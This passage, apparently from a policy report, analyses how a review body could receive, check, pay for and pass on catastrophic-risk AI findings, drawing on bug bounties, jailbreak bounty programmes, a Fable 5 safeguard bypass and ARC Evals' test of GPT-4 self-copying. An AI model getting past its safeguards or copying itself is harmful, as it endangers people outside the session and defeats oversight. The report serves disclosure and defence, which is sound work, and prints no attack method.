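# Designing disclosure and reward processes for catastrophic-risk findings

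## What counts as a catastrophic-risk finding, and where the idea of a review body came from

A catastrophic-risk finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the conduct of the company that develops it, could contribute to mass harm. Anyone who holds such evidence, whether a security researcher, a user or an employee, could publish it, but that might help someone cause the harm. They could instead send it to the developer, which might fix the problem or suppress the evidence. One proposed solution is a review body, an organisation or set of organisations that would take in findings in confidence, check them, pay the people who reported them and pass the findings to those able to act. No existing organisation appears to do all of this. Most of these functions come from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws. The idea of applying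 them to catastrophic risks is recent and has not been worked out in much detail.

### Findings, flaws and incidents

People who report problems with AI systems use several overlapping words for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms as part of building a common reporting form for developers, security agencies and incident databases. Its broadest term, "flaw", means a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. An "incident" is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They differ mainly in that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second,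 usually for software threats.

The form makes the distinction a little clearer, because reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If a model tells a trusting patient to take the wrong dose, the flaw is a hazard. If a determined user can get around the model's safeguards by prompting it, the flaw is a vulnerability. If either one leads to a poisoning, the poisoning is an incident.

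The term "finding" is narrower than "flaw" because it excludes anything that could not contribute to mass harm, which is nearly everything that people report. It is also broader because it includes the conduct of developers. A company that runs a safety test, dislikes the result and keeps it private may have a model with no flaw that an outsider could point to. The danger arises partly because other people don't know the result, and a definition based on the use of a system does not easily cover that.

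Whether a finding is catastrophic depends on the scale of the harm, its likelihood, and the time left to act. Scale includes more than the number of deaths. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society, and people who worry about human extinction may rank it far above a disaster that kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors to rebuild. Likelihood means how much the flaw adds to the chance of disaster, which is harder to estimate than the chance itself. The time left to act depends on how soon someone else could find the flaw compared with how long it would take to repair. If a stranger could rediscover it next week and engineers need a year to repair it, the flaw is urgent even if the harm is not especially probable.

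### Bounties, disclosure and information hazards

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a description of the process by HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies. The business first sets a budget and a scope, meaning which systems hackers may test and how. A hacker who finds a bug reports what it is, how it affects the product and how severe it is, with enough steps for the developers to reproduce it. Once the developers confirm the bug, the company pays. Rewards usually rise with severity. Avala, which produces training data for self-driving vehicles and robots, offers from $25 for an informational report up to $1,500 for a critical one, with bonuses for quality and novelty. It also promises in writing not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under the stated rules, a commitment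 known as a safe harbour. PortSwigger's *New web targets for the discerning hacker* (2021) reports that one non-profit platform, Open Bug Bounty, had 22,000 registered researchers and about a million disclosures, which had led to about half a million patches.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. It keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while engineers work on it, and the promise of eventual publication gives the engineers a reason to hurry. Some programmes don't promise publication. Polymesh, a blockchain project, forbids people who report a vulnerability from telling any third party about it until Polymesh has confirmed that the problem is dealt with, so the vendor alone decides when the embargo ends.

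Some true information is dangerous whoever holds it. LessWrong's *Information hazards* refers to a 2011 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem. *What are information hazards?* reports his definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm. *Types of information hazards* lists the "idea hazard", where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification, and the "attention hazard", where pointing to something potent raises the risk even though the facts are already known. Keeping information secret can also cause harm, and Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology, give as much of their framework to the harms of secrecy as to the harms of sharing.

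### Where the software model breaks down

A report of an ordinary software bug is sensitive only until a patch makes it obsolete, but a report on a route to mass harm may stay dangerous for as long as anyone can read it. The steps that let a developer reproduce the problem are also instructions for exploiting it, and every assessor who sees them could leak or misuse them. The reward itself can create an attention hazard, because people who hear that somebody earned a very large sum for an undisclosed danger learn that there is something to look for.

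Catastrophic-risk findings can also be hard to fix. Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties, its name for bounties on the behaviour of AI models, to do less for AI than bug bounties do for security, because developers find it harder to fix problems in AI systems quickly. Software vendors can be slow too (Open Bug Bounty's own figures amount to one patch for every two disclosures), but they can usually locate the faulty code. Retraining a model or adding a filter may suppress one form of a behaviour and leave others. Some dangers lie outside any product and have no known defence. For these, an embargo that lasts until a fix is ready would never end, and the usual reason for telling the vendor first no longer applies.

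In a vendor's own bug bounty, the company receives the report, judges it, sets the reward and decides when anyone else may hear of it. This works tolerably well when the company wants the bug fixed, but badly when the finding is that the company has misled a regulator, or when admitting the problem would delay a profitable release. Rethink Priorities noticed a milder version of this problem, in which a developer that insists on private submissions would be paying people to keep quiet about examples of danger they might otherwise have published.

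### The proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum

The idea of paying bounties for flaws in AI systems, rather than for ways to break into a company's computers, goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in which Miles Brundage and colleagues argued for "bias and safety bounties." The idea of a panel that would buy reports of unknown catastrophic risks, whatever their source, appeared a little later in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

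The forum lists the post's author only as anonymous. The post probably dates from 2021, because HaydnBelfield, who joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in January 2017, mentioned four years of work there in a reply. The author credited the idea to another post, possibly *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty for coming up with a good bounty* (Spartz, 2021), which invited suggestions for prizes related to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

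The motive was that people cannot prepare for a danger they have not noticed. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* gives the standard example of nuclear winter. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but almost forty years passed before anyone realised that using them could cause one. A bounty might lead people to notice such dangers sooner.

Under the scheme, one or more organisations would keep a well-defined list of known existential risks, and perhaps a second, private list of those too dangerous to mention. Anyone could submit a risk missing from the list, and it would qualify if it met criteria for timeframe, impact and likelihood. The author left the thresholds open (such as 30 years or 200, and extinction or a massive fall in population), reasoning that organisations with different ethical views would set them differently.

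Payment would rise with likelihood and impact. The only worked figure was $100 million for a risk with annual odds above 5 per cent. Odds like that compound to about 40 per cent over a decade. Few reporters will ever bring a risk that large, so the example gives little guidance on the small and uncertain probabilities that most of them would report. The person disclosing the risk would supply the first estimates, which the parties would then negotiate in rounds, so the starting number would come from someone who gains if it is high. To set the best bounty, the organisers would have to estimate how many more disclosures a larger sum would draw and what else the money could do. The fund would have to sit idle, or at most in passive investments, because potential reporters would not trust a bounty that the organisers might already have spent. A large enough prize might also attract private backers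 who would pay for an open-ended search in return for a share. Alternatively, the organisation could fund a researcher's work directly, in stages.

For risks that were also information hazards, the panel would deal with the reporter privately. It would have to keep the payout secret or accept that the public would know about a payment but not the reason for it. The reporter would also need to be anonymous, because their name and specialism could reveal the subject. The author suggested using anonymising software or a physical address for letters. The panel would then have to decide how to respond to each risk. Some would call for research, others for lobbying or a discreet approach to an intelligence agency, and for a few the author could only hope that nobody else would ever find them.

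A single panel might do all this, or several organisations might share the work, each appointing members and contributing money. The author preferred an arrangement that allowed for several ethical viewpoints, but did not say which duties to separate or why. In a note now at the top of the post, the author concedes that the people who replied opposed the idea, mostly because they feared that a prize for new dangers would encourage people to think them up.

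The entry rule would also have made the scheme unsuitable for AI findings. In the discussion, the author explained that the bounty was for whole categories of risk that nobody had yet taken seriously, and the post treats AI as a known category. A method for defeating the safeguards on every leading model would therefore have earned nothing. A review body for AI findings can use the proposal's mechanism, but it needs to pay for specific evidence within a known category.

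Others arrived at parts of the same problem separately. *niplav's shortform* presents a scheme by two authors to reward researchers for not publishing hazardous information. The pair thought it would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity and more good than harm in AI capabilities research. *How to disclose a new x-risk?* (harsimony, 2022) asked where a person should take such a discovery. The first person to answer knew of no organisation or written guidance and suggested emailing people with a record of taking these risks seriously. Another respondent, Gregory Lewis, recommended disclosing in the way that "maximally advantages good actors over bad actors". Some months later, a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, posted a contact form and asked people to leave sensitive details out of it. The form gave people a way to make contact, but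 it came with no published rules for checking, payment or onward disclosure.

### Three cases and five functions

Three hypothetical cases will serve to test any design.

In the shared jailbreak case, an outsider finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests, and it works on the biology safeguards of three developers' models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered a bounty for such methods. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar programme, run with HackerOne, to test an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's technique for guarding against jailbreaks. But company programmes cover only the company's own products. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent and admitted only vetted applicants. The outsider would have to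 approach each of the three firms separately because, as Longpre and colleagues found, developers rarely seem to share reports with competitors. If one firm announced that it had patched its model, it might also alert attackers to the weakness in the other two.

The employee's report comes from someone who has evidence that a developer hid a dangerous test result. The developer would normally receive such a report, but here it is the accused. The evidence is probably internal documents that few people have seen, so sharing them may identify whoever passed them on. Outsiders can't confirm the evidence by prompting a public model.

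A hazard without a fix is a newly identified way to cause mass harm, with no known defence. It counts as a finding if an AI system makes that method possible or easier to use. There may be no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for, and the description of the problem is the most dangerous part of the case.

A review body would need to perform five functions in each of them:

- Receive: give reporters a confidential way in, and record who reported what and when without collecting more dangerous detail than the next step needs.
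- Check: begin with triage, a first sorting by validity, severity and urgency, and then establish whether the finding is true.
- Price: set the bounty, the sum that the body advertises in advance for a finding of a stated kind.
- Allocate: decide the award, the sum that a particular reporter actually gets, including when two people report the same thing or when one builds on another's work.
- Pass on: choose who learns of the finding, in what order, in how much detail and under what embargo.

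A software vendor with a bug bounty can do all five in one office because it owns the product, controls the money and can make the fix. In the case of the shared jailbreak, the fixes are in the hands of three rival companies. In the case of the employee's report, the developer has an interest in the outcome of every step. In the case of the hazard without a fix, the only people able to help may work in a government department that has never advertised a bounty.

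## Whether to pay for dangerous findings at all

A review body could receive, check and pass on findings without paying anybody for them. Whether it should also offer money is a separate question. The case for paying rests on five premises:

- Developers miss dangerous flaws in their own systems.
- Money brings more reports, or brings them earlier.
- Defenders hear of a flaw before attackers do.
- Somebody can act on the report.
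- The search creates less danger than it removes.

All of these conditions have to hold. A programme could attract excellent reports and still do harm if nobody can fix the problems they describe, or if the searchers leak what they find.

### Whether outsiders find what developers miss, and whether money helps

Developers can miss flaws in their own models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch a narrower bypass was discovered, and on 12 June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back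 worldwide after a two-week government ban*, researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one, but much weaker models could do the same. The testers had therefore missed a real flaw, though perhaps not a very dangerous one. Because the researchers worked for one of Anthropic's partners, the episode is better evidence that outsiders find flaws than that prizes prompt them to look.

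The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from Google, which roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bug bounty in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using Google's records of 957 bugs. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37 per cent, but there was no definitive statistical evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase. The evidence was clearer for high-value bugs, which became more common. The number of new participants did not grow, but a few very productive researchers joined and some veterans turned to more valuable targets.

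That is encouraging for a body that wants a small number of serious reports. But no other large programme raised its rewards in the same period, so Google may have drawn some of this effort away from other companies. If a review body did the same, its own count of reports would overstate the overall gain. The comparison also can't show whether anyone reported a given bug sooner than they otherwise would have. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) cites earlier research in which larger rewards were associated with more reports, even though many organisations received fewer reports over time.

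### Levermore's study and the ChatGPT contest

Software is only a partial guide to AI, and in 2023 there was little else to go on. Patrick Levermore wrote the study of safety bounties for Rethink Priorities between January and June of that year. He drew on interviews with eleven people, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, on the 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, on a report by the Algorithmic Justice League about bounties for algorithmic harms, and on reflections from a contest that OpenAI had held. He concluded that bounties were worth a trial and recommended three designs, in this order:

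| Design | Who runs it | Who can enter | Top prize | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for dangerous capabilities | An independent organisation or a government | Anyone, using public models | $1 million | $500,000 and 4 months of staff time |
| A contest that a panel judges on broad criteria | The developer | Anyone, using public models | $10,000 | $50,000 and 1 to 1.5 months |
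| A week of testing on private systems | The developer, with a third party to vet entrants | About 20 invited people | $100,000 | $260,000 and 4 to 6 months |

(The staff-time figures are ranges because two of his stated totals differ from the sum of their parts.) He preferred published thresholds partly because organisers of other AI prizes had told him that precise criteria attract more talented people. Such criteria also make it safer to advertise a large sum.

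Levermore did not expect any single entry to improve safety much. He hoped that many entries together would show developers which weaknesses were most common, and that the programmes would identify people worth hiring and produce examples that could persuade policymakers. A body concerned with catastrophe wants the rare report that matters by itself, so his favourable verdict only partly applies to it.

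One researcher's closest precedent was OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), which offered up to 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using the company's models. It drew 1,500 entries in a month, or about $7 in prizes per entry. He felt that none of them had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable update, though some added examples of problems they already knew about. He mainly blamed OpenAI's contest design, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples that pointed to one specific problem.

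The contest was a poor test of whether people will report catastrophic flaws. Three OpenAI employees scored the entries on three equally weighted criteria: whether an entry shed light on harms in "non-adversarial conditions" (ordinary use by people who are not trying to cause harm), whether it was novel, and whether it offered ideas for collecting feedback from a wider range of people. OpenAI's staff spent about two days on the criteria and a few more on the judging. A bigger prize for a precisely described danger might have done just as badly, but we can't tell from this contest.

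Companies have since tried that. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer five fixed questions about biological safety, and in July OpenAI (2026) made the scheme an ongoing private programme with a larger reward. Its ordinary security bounty now pays up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes a contest outside the developers' own programmes, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. This is closer to the independent programme that Levermore put first. Companies that keep raising their rewards presumably find the reports worth having, but that does not show that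 a bounty has prevented a disaster.

### Reaching defenders first, and acting on the report

Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that if a system has the potential for dangerous misuse, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably discover it anyway. A bounty then mostly improves the odds that someone well-intentioned finds it first. Rice's company sells bounty programmes, and his argument is stronger for weaknesses that many people are already looking for. Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous capabilities, worried that bounty hunters would share techniques that others could use. The two views are compatible, and which matters more depends on the flaw.

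Getting a finding to defenders first is of little use if they can't act on it. After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocking one technique is a rather narrow fix, however. The filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, and The Decoder reports that the company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

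A programme can allow for this in its rules. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks. For flaws outside the bounty's listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only when the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A review body could also ask for a plausible remedy before it advertised a reward. Withdrawing the model while the developer works on a repair could count as a remedy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date access returned, so the model had been unavailable for nearly three weeks.

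### When a paid search does more harm than good

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Take one dangerous flaw that a paid search would uncover. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker finds it anyway, *f* the chance that reporting it leads to a fix in time, and *l* the chance that the search leaks it to someone who will use it. Without the search, the chance of an attack is *r*. With the search, fixes reduce that chance to *r*(1 − *f*), but leaks add *l*. Paying for the search helps only if

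*r*(1 − *f*) + *l* < *r*, or more simply, *r* × *f* > *l*.

Suppose that attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw and that a report has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a fix. The search then does more good than harm only if the chance of a leak is below 6 per cent. If Rice is right and attackers are almost certain to find the flaw, the limit rises to nearly 60 per cent. If there is no fix, *f* is zero and paying for the search never helps, however small the chance of a leak.

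These figures are illustrative and depend on several assumptions. One is that every leak does harm, even when a fix follows. If the fix also stops people who learned of the flaw through the leak, a leak does harm only when the fix fails (40 per cent of the time) and no attacker would have found the flaw independently (90 per cent). The limit then rises from 6 per cent to about 17 per cent (6 divided by 0.36).

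Other omissions make the model too favourable to paying. It leaves out the chance that somebody would have reported the flaw for free in time. If that chance was 50 per cent, the benefit halves, and the limit falls from 6 per cent to 3. The model also treats *r* as fixed, although a large public prize could draw attackers' attention to the subject. It omits the search's chance of success because that scales the fixes and the leaks equally, but people who search and fail still learn techniques they might pass on.

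The formula also leaves out the harm the remedy can cause. In the Fable 5 case, many customers lost access because of a bypass whose output weaker models could also produce. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Until they have one, even an accurate report could lead to a response out of proportion to the danger.

Levermore was not confident that bounties would stay beneficial as models became more capable. He expected *l* to rise, especially if it also covers accidents during testing. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but did so inside a virtual environment. A hunter who tried something similar with a stronger model on the open internet might start an irreversible process. Levermore recommended an annual review of how dangerous public testing had become and how much access hunters could safely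 have. He thought it possible but unlikely that the risk would ever justify stopping. An organiser can suspend a programme quickly, so a short trial is fairly safe, but participants will still remember what they learned.

### A prize for dangerous ideas, or a hotline?

HaydnBelfield called the forum proposal a prize for coming up with dangerous ideas, and said that public information had already inspired several states and terrorist groups to pursue biological weapons. He also said that the Cambridge centre where he worked had sometimes thought of a possible new contributor to existential risk and decided not to publish it. People who lost out on the prize, or who wanted more attention than it gave them, might publish their ideas anyway.

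This objection seems right when applied to a general reward for new ways to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against OpenAI's biology programme, where the company has already written the questions and the hunter only has to find a way past the safeguards. A winner has found a dangerous weakness in a product but has not had to think of a new weapon. The forum author also suggested, as a precaution, admitting only people who could show that they were conscientious and mentally stable, but did not know how practical this would be. OpenAI vets people by experience and affiliation, which is easier but reveals less about their motives.

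Another commenter preferred an "infohazard hotline", where people could privately share a worrying idea with a trusted expert in the relevant field. The proposal's author liked this because it would appeal to people who wanted to help rather than make money, though some might still look for dangers out of curiosity or for fame.

Paying people to search creates dangerous knowledge that might not otherwise exist, while a hotline receives what someone already knows. Once a person holds a finding, the relevant *l* is only the extra chance of a leak from telling the review body. That could be negative if the person would otherwise have posted the idea online or asked strangers what to do with it. Receiving a report can therefore be worthwhile even when there is no fix.

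A hotline won't persuade a skilled researcher to spend three months testing a safeguard, while Google's experience suggests that money can redirect that kind of effort. It also offers nothing to someone who would lose their salary by calling. If the hotline sometimes paid callers, others would hear about it and start looking for things to report, and it would slowly turn into a bounty. A review body could run both a bounty with advertised prices for specific flaws that developers can fix and a confidential hotline with no advertised price for everything else.

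### Worthless entries and silenced warnings

Both channels would attract a lot of rubbish. HaydnBelfield mentioned that his centre received books of Biblical prediction in the post, and the forum author proposed telling such people in advance that they were wasting their time. This is unlikely to deter many of them. Bug bounties have the same problem even with technical entrants. Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google lead to no bug, and AI systems now make poor reports easier to write.

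At 20 minutes per entry, assessing the 1,500 entries in OpenAI's contest would take one person 500 hours, or about three months. Adding assessors would speed this up but also let more people see the dangerous entries. A narrow test that the entrant can run and the organiser can repeat would help more than a warning on the website. Open-ended reports may have no such test, which is another reason not to advertise a prize for them.

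Confidentiality terms again raise Levermore's worry that a private bounty pays people to keep quiet. Akash Wasil told him that public tests of Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, had done very little harm and had led policymakers to invite safety researchers to discuss longer-term risks. The rules of OpenAI's 2022 contest let the company publish winning entries, but it had released none by the time Levermore wrote. The GPT-5.5 biology programme went further, with a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

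Some secrecy is reasonable. Nobody should publish a working method for getting past biological safeguards just because it would make news. But the public can learn that a company's safeguards failed, and whether the company has fixed them, without learning the method. Levermore proposed that organisers publish submissions by default and explain in public why they withhold any, under a policy they announce before the contest starts. For a review body that handles mass-harm findings, publishing a short notice by default and keeping the method secret would probably be safer. Even a notice could attract attackers to an unrepaired model, so its timing matters. Levermore also observed that confidentiality isn't unique to bounties. Auditors and professional testers usually work under contract to the developer, and he expected their findings to be less likely to become public than those of an open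 contest.

### Paying in the three cases

The shared jailbreak is the best candidate for a paid search. Many people already try to get past the safeguards of public models, so *r* may be high. Suppose it is 50 per cent. But the flaw remains usable until all three developers fix it. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of doing so in time, the chance that all three succeed is only about 22 per cent, so leakage must stay below 11 per cent. If better coordination raised each developer's chance to 90 per cent, the leakage limit would rise to about 36 per cent. Getting the third company to act could therefore matter more than attracting another hunter. Separate confidentiality agreements would make coordination harder, because a participant bound by terms like those of OpenAI's biology programme might not be free to warn the other two developers that the same method worked on their models.

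The employee already has the evidence, so nobody needs to pay for a search. A standing reward for hidden test results might encourage staff to go through confidential files they otherwise have no reason to open. The formula must also be read differently here, because the danger may come from the developer releasing an unsafe model rather than from an attacker. The chance of a harmful leak is probably low, since an attacker would learn little from the news that a company hid a result, though they might learn more from the test records. So the body should receive the report. Whether it pays depends on what the employee stands to lose by coming forward and whether a payment would make the evidence look less credible. Existing contests offer little guidance because their organisers often have reason to exclude staff. OpenAI, for example, barred its employees and their families from the 2022 contest.

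A hazard with no known defence fails the test for a paid search. Researchers might develop a defence before an attacker acts, so *f* may not be zero. But with a 5 per cent chance of that and a 10 per cent chance that an attacker finds the hazard anyway, the search would have to leak less than 0.5 per cent of the time, which seems hard to guarantee. The commenter who proposed the hotline added that defences against pandemics often work against many diseases at once, so those who build them may not need a list of every possible threat. Someone who already knows of a hazard with no defence should still have somewhere to report it, starting with an outline that omits the details. Without an advertised reward, some of these people may never come forward, but a public prize would lead others to search for hazards that nobody can yet defend against.

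## Receiving reports in confidence

Someone with a dangerous finding often has a reason to stay anonymous. An outsider may have broken a developer's rules to obtain it, and an employee could lose their job. The review body would still like to know who the person is, because it may need to ask them questions, judge their expertise and pay them a reward. It also has to keep the dangerous details from its own staff until someone qualified needs to read them.

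### Degrees of anonymity

Nobody, including the review body, can identify an anonymous reporter. A pseudonymous reporter uses the same false name in every message, so the body can hold a conversation with them without learning who they are. A confidential reporter tells the body their real name, and the body promises to keep it secret.

| | Follow-up questions | Credibility | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
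| Anonymous | None, unless the reporter happens to write again | Depends entirely on the evidence in the report | Hardly possible, since anyone could claim the money |
| Pseudonymous | Possible while the reporter keeps checking for messages | Can grow over several good reports | Possible through an intermediary, though the body can't easily check who receives it |
| Confidential | Easy | The body can check the person's job and training | Simple, but leaves bank and tax records |

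People often use "anonymous" to describe pseudonymous reporting as well. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a channel for people who work with AI providers, includes a secure inbox where they can answer questions while remaining anonymous. In the terms used here, these reporters are pseudonymous, because the inbox ties each message to the same unknown person.

Longpre and colleagues had to decide whether their reporting form should allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who might face retaliation, but it makes it harder to verify their claims and agree on a publication date with them. An early version of the form required contact details, but the final version makes them optional and explains why giving them helps.

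Confidentiality is vulnerable because the body keeps a list of reporters' names, which someone could steal or a court could order it to hand over. An outside organisation could hold the names instead, as happens in aviation safety. The form by Longpre and colleagues replaces each reporter's identifier with a hash, a code that nobody can reverse. Unless the system mixes in a secret value, this may not protect an employee of a small company, because anyone with a staff list could hash every address and look for a match.

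The content of a report can also identify its source. If only six people saw a test result, the developer can narrow the source to those six, even if the body never learned a name. A pseudonym is probably the best default, with confidentiality available to those who want an ordinary payment or whose evidence depends on the job they hold. In both cases, the body must control which details it passes on as carefully as it would protect a name.

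### A staged intake

Open Philanthropy used a contact form that kept sensitive details out of the first message, and offered to arrange something more secure, such as a phone call, if those details turned out to be necessary. Gregory Lewis also advised people who wanted to talk to him to leave out particulars at first. A review body could turn this practice into a four-step procedure.

The reporter begins with a short message that would do little harm if it leaked. It gives a broad risk category (biological, cyber or developer misconduct, for example), the system or company concerned and a contact key. The category has to stay broad because a precise one could give away the idea. The contact key is the public half of an encryption key pair. The body uses it to encrypt replies that only the holder of the private half can read, and the reporter can use the private half to prove that later messages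 come from the same person.

This first message should also cover whether the reporter has published the finding or soon will, and who must not hear about the report. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about publication to decide what to handle first, but only two of the forms in the study ask about it. Knowing who must not hear about the report matters most when the finding accuses a developer.

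A message this vague is hard to rank, since a crank and an expert can both claim to have found something terrible. The reporter can describe their background and the kind of harm without giving the method, and the body can ask a few fixed questions. If in doubt, it should reply. Lewis said he would much rather be pestered with a mistaken worry than see a real hazard spread because its finder was too nervous to get in touch.

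Next, the body offers a choice of secure channels, such as an encrypted inbox, a call or a meeting, because no single channel suits everybody. An outsider may mainly fear hackers, while an employee has to avoid any phone, laptop or network that the employer manages.

The reporter hands over full details only after triage, and only to a specialist whom the body has named. The intake staff never see these details. Knowing the specialist's name lets the reporter check their expertise and object if, for example, the specialist used to work for the developer. However, somebody could pose as a reporter to find out who the specialists are, so the body should not give out a name until the first message has passed triage.

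The last element is a receipt with a timestamp, which can matter if two people claim the same finding. If the body issued it only for a complete report, people would rush to send everything at once, which would defeat the purpose of the earlier steps. To avoid this, the reporter writes the full report at the start, adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. They send only the fingerprint with the first message, and the body signs it, adds the time and sends it back.

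The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the report, and changing a single letter of the text would produce a different fingerprint. When the specialist receives the report and the random number, they can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the same text existed on the earlier date. The random number prevents anyone from checking guesses about the report's contents against the fingerprint. People might still deposit dozens of speculative reports and reveal only the one that proved right, so a receipt should lapse if the full report doesn't follow within, say, 30 days of the body's request.

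### What existing forms collect

No existing form works quite like this. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four were forms for reports to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other eight came from security organisations, incident databases, a bounty platform and the OECD. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tested prototypes of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

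The first of five problems the study identifies is that people can't find the reporting channels. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and those who did were often unsure what would happen to a report. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws.

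Another problem is that some systems accept only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harms in ways that don't match. The number of required fields ranges from 4 on OpenAI's security form to as many as 20 on that of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Reporters want short forms, but a short form can leave out what an engineer needs. Most systems record only the model's name, although developers also want to know its version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product.

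The fourth problem is that recipients don't share reports with each other, which makes the shared jailbreak so laborious to report. The last problem involves material that is illegal even to possess, mainly sexual images of children. Few systems warn reporters that sending the evidence could itself be an offence.

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, accepts every kind of flaw. Three yes-or-no questions at the start determine which others appear. The form has six required fields (their appendix gives six to eight) and a longer path of up to 30. It doesn't have to store reports. A reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone, or have the system send it to several recipients at once. It is still unknown whether the form leads to more or better reports, since it has only been tested in the sessions with prototypes.

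A body that handles catastrophic findings would have to change FLARE-AI's form. The optional fields include steps to reproduce a flaw and files of evidence, which a first message should omit. A report that stays on someone's own computer also has no independent proof of its date. But FLARE-AI's treatment of child abuse images is a good model. Child safety organisations recommended sending the evidence to a specialist authority and a cleaned-up report to everyone else. Some experts suggested removing the free-text box, in case people typed in what they were supposed to leave out. The same precautions would work for biological details.

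The obvious first place to report a flaw in one company's product is still that company's own channel, if it has one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent of the companies, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that build the main models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel.

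A company that has a reporting channel may not want every report. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, eight excluded them. Google's reasons included that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not when a jailbreak gets past biological safeguards, because the people at risk are outside the session. Eight companies, including OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. The data end in August 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to pay for some safety reports.

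### The outsider's legal exposure

An outsider who tests a model has usually agreed to its terms of service. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that these terms often prohibit reverse engineering and automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of them can deter good-faith researchers. A company might close the tester's account or sue them. HackerOne wants this research exempted from copyright restrictions and has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protection for good-faith security research to AI.

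Computer-misuse laws are a more serious threat because they can lead to prosecution. They generally punish unauthorised access to a system. Persuading a chatbot to break its rules through an ordinary account may only be a breach of contract, while opening another customer's files is much more likely to be a crime. Many findings fall between the two, and company policies offer little help. Piao and colleagues found that, among policies that did not mention AI but told researchers to obey the law, three-quarters named no particular law.

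Good intentions may be no defence for having material that is illegal to possess. A review body should find out before it opens whether the law where it operates treats any information about weapons this way, since its own staff could be liable along with the reporter.

Safe harbours reduce some of these risks. They appeared in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that did not. But a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor, or a second company whose model the reporter also tested, could still take legal action. A review body can't promise protection on a developer's behalf, though it could make a written safe harbour a condition of receiving reports.

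### Protection for employees

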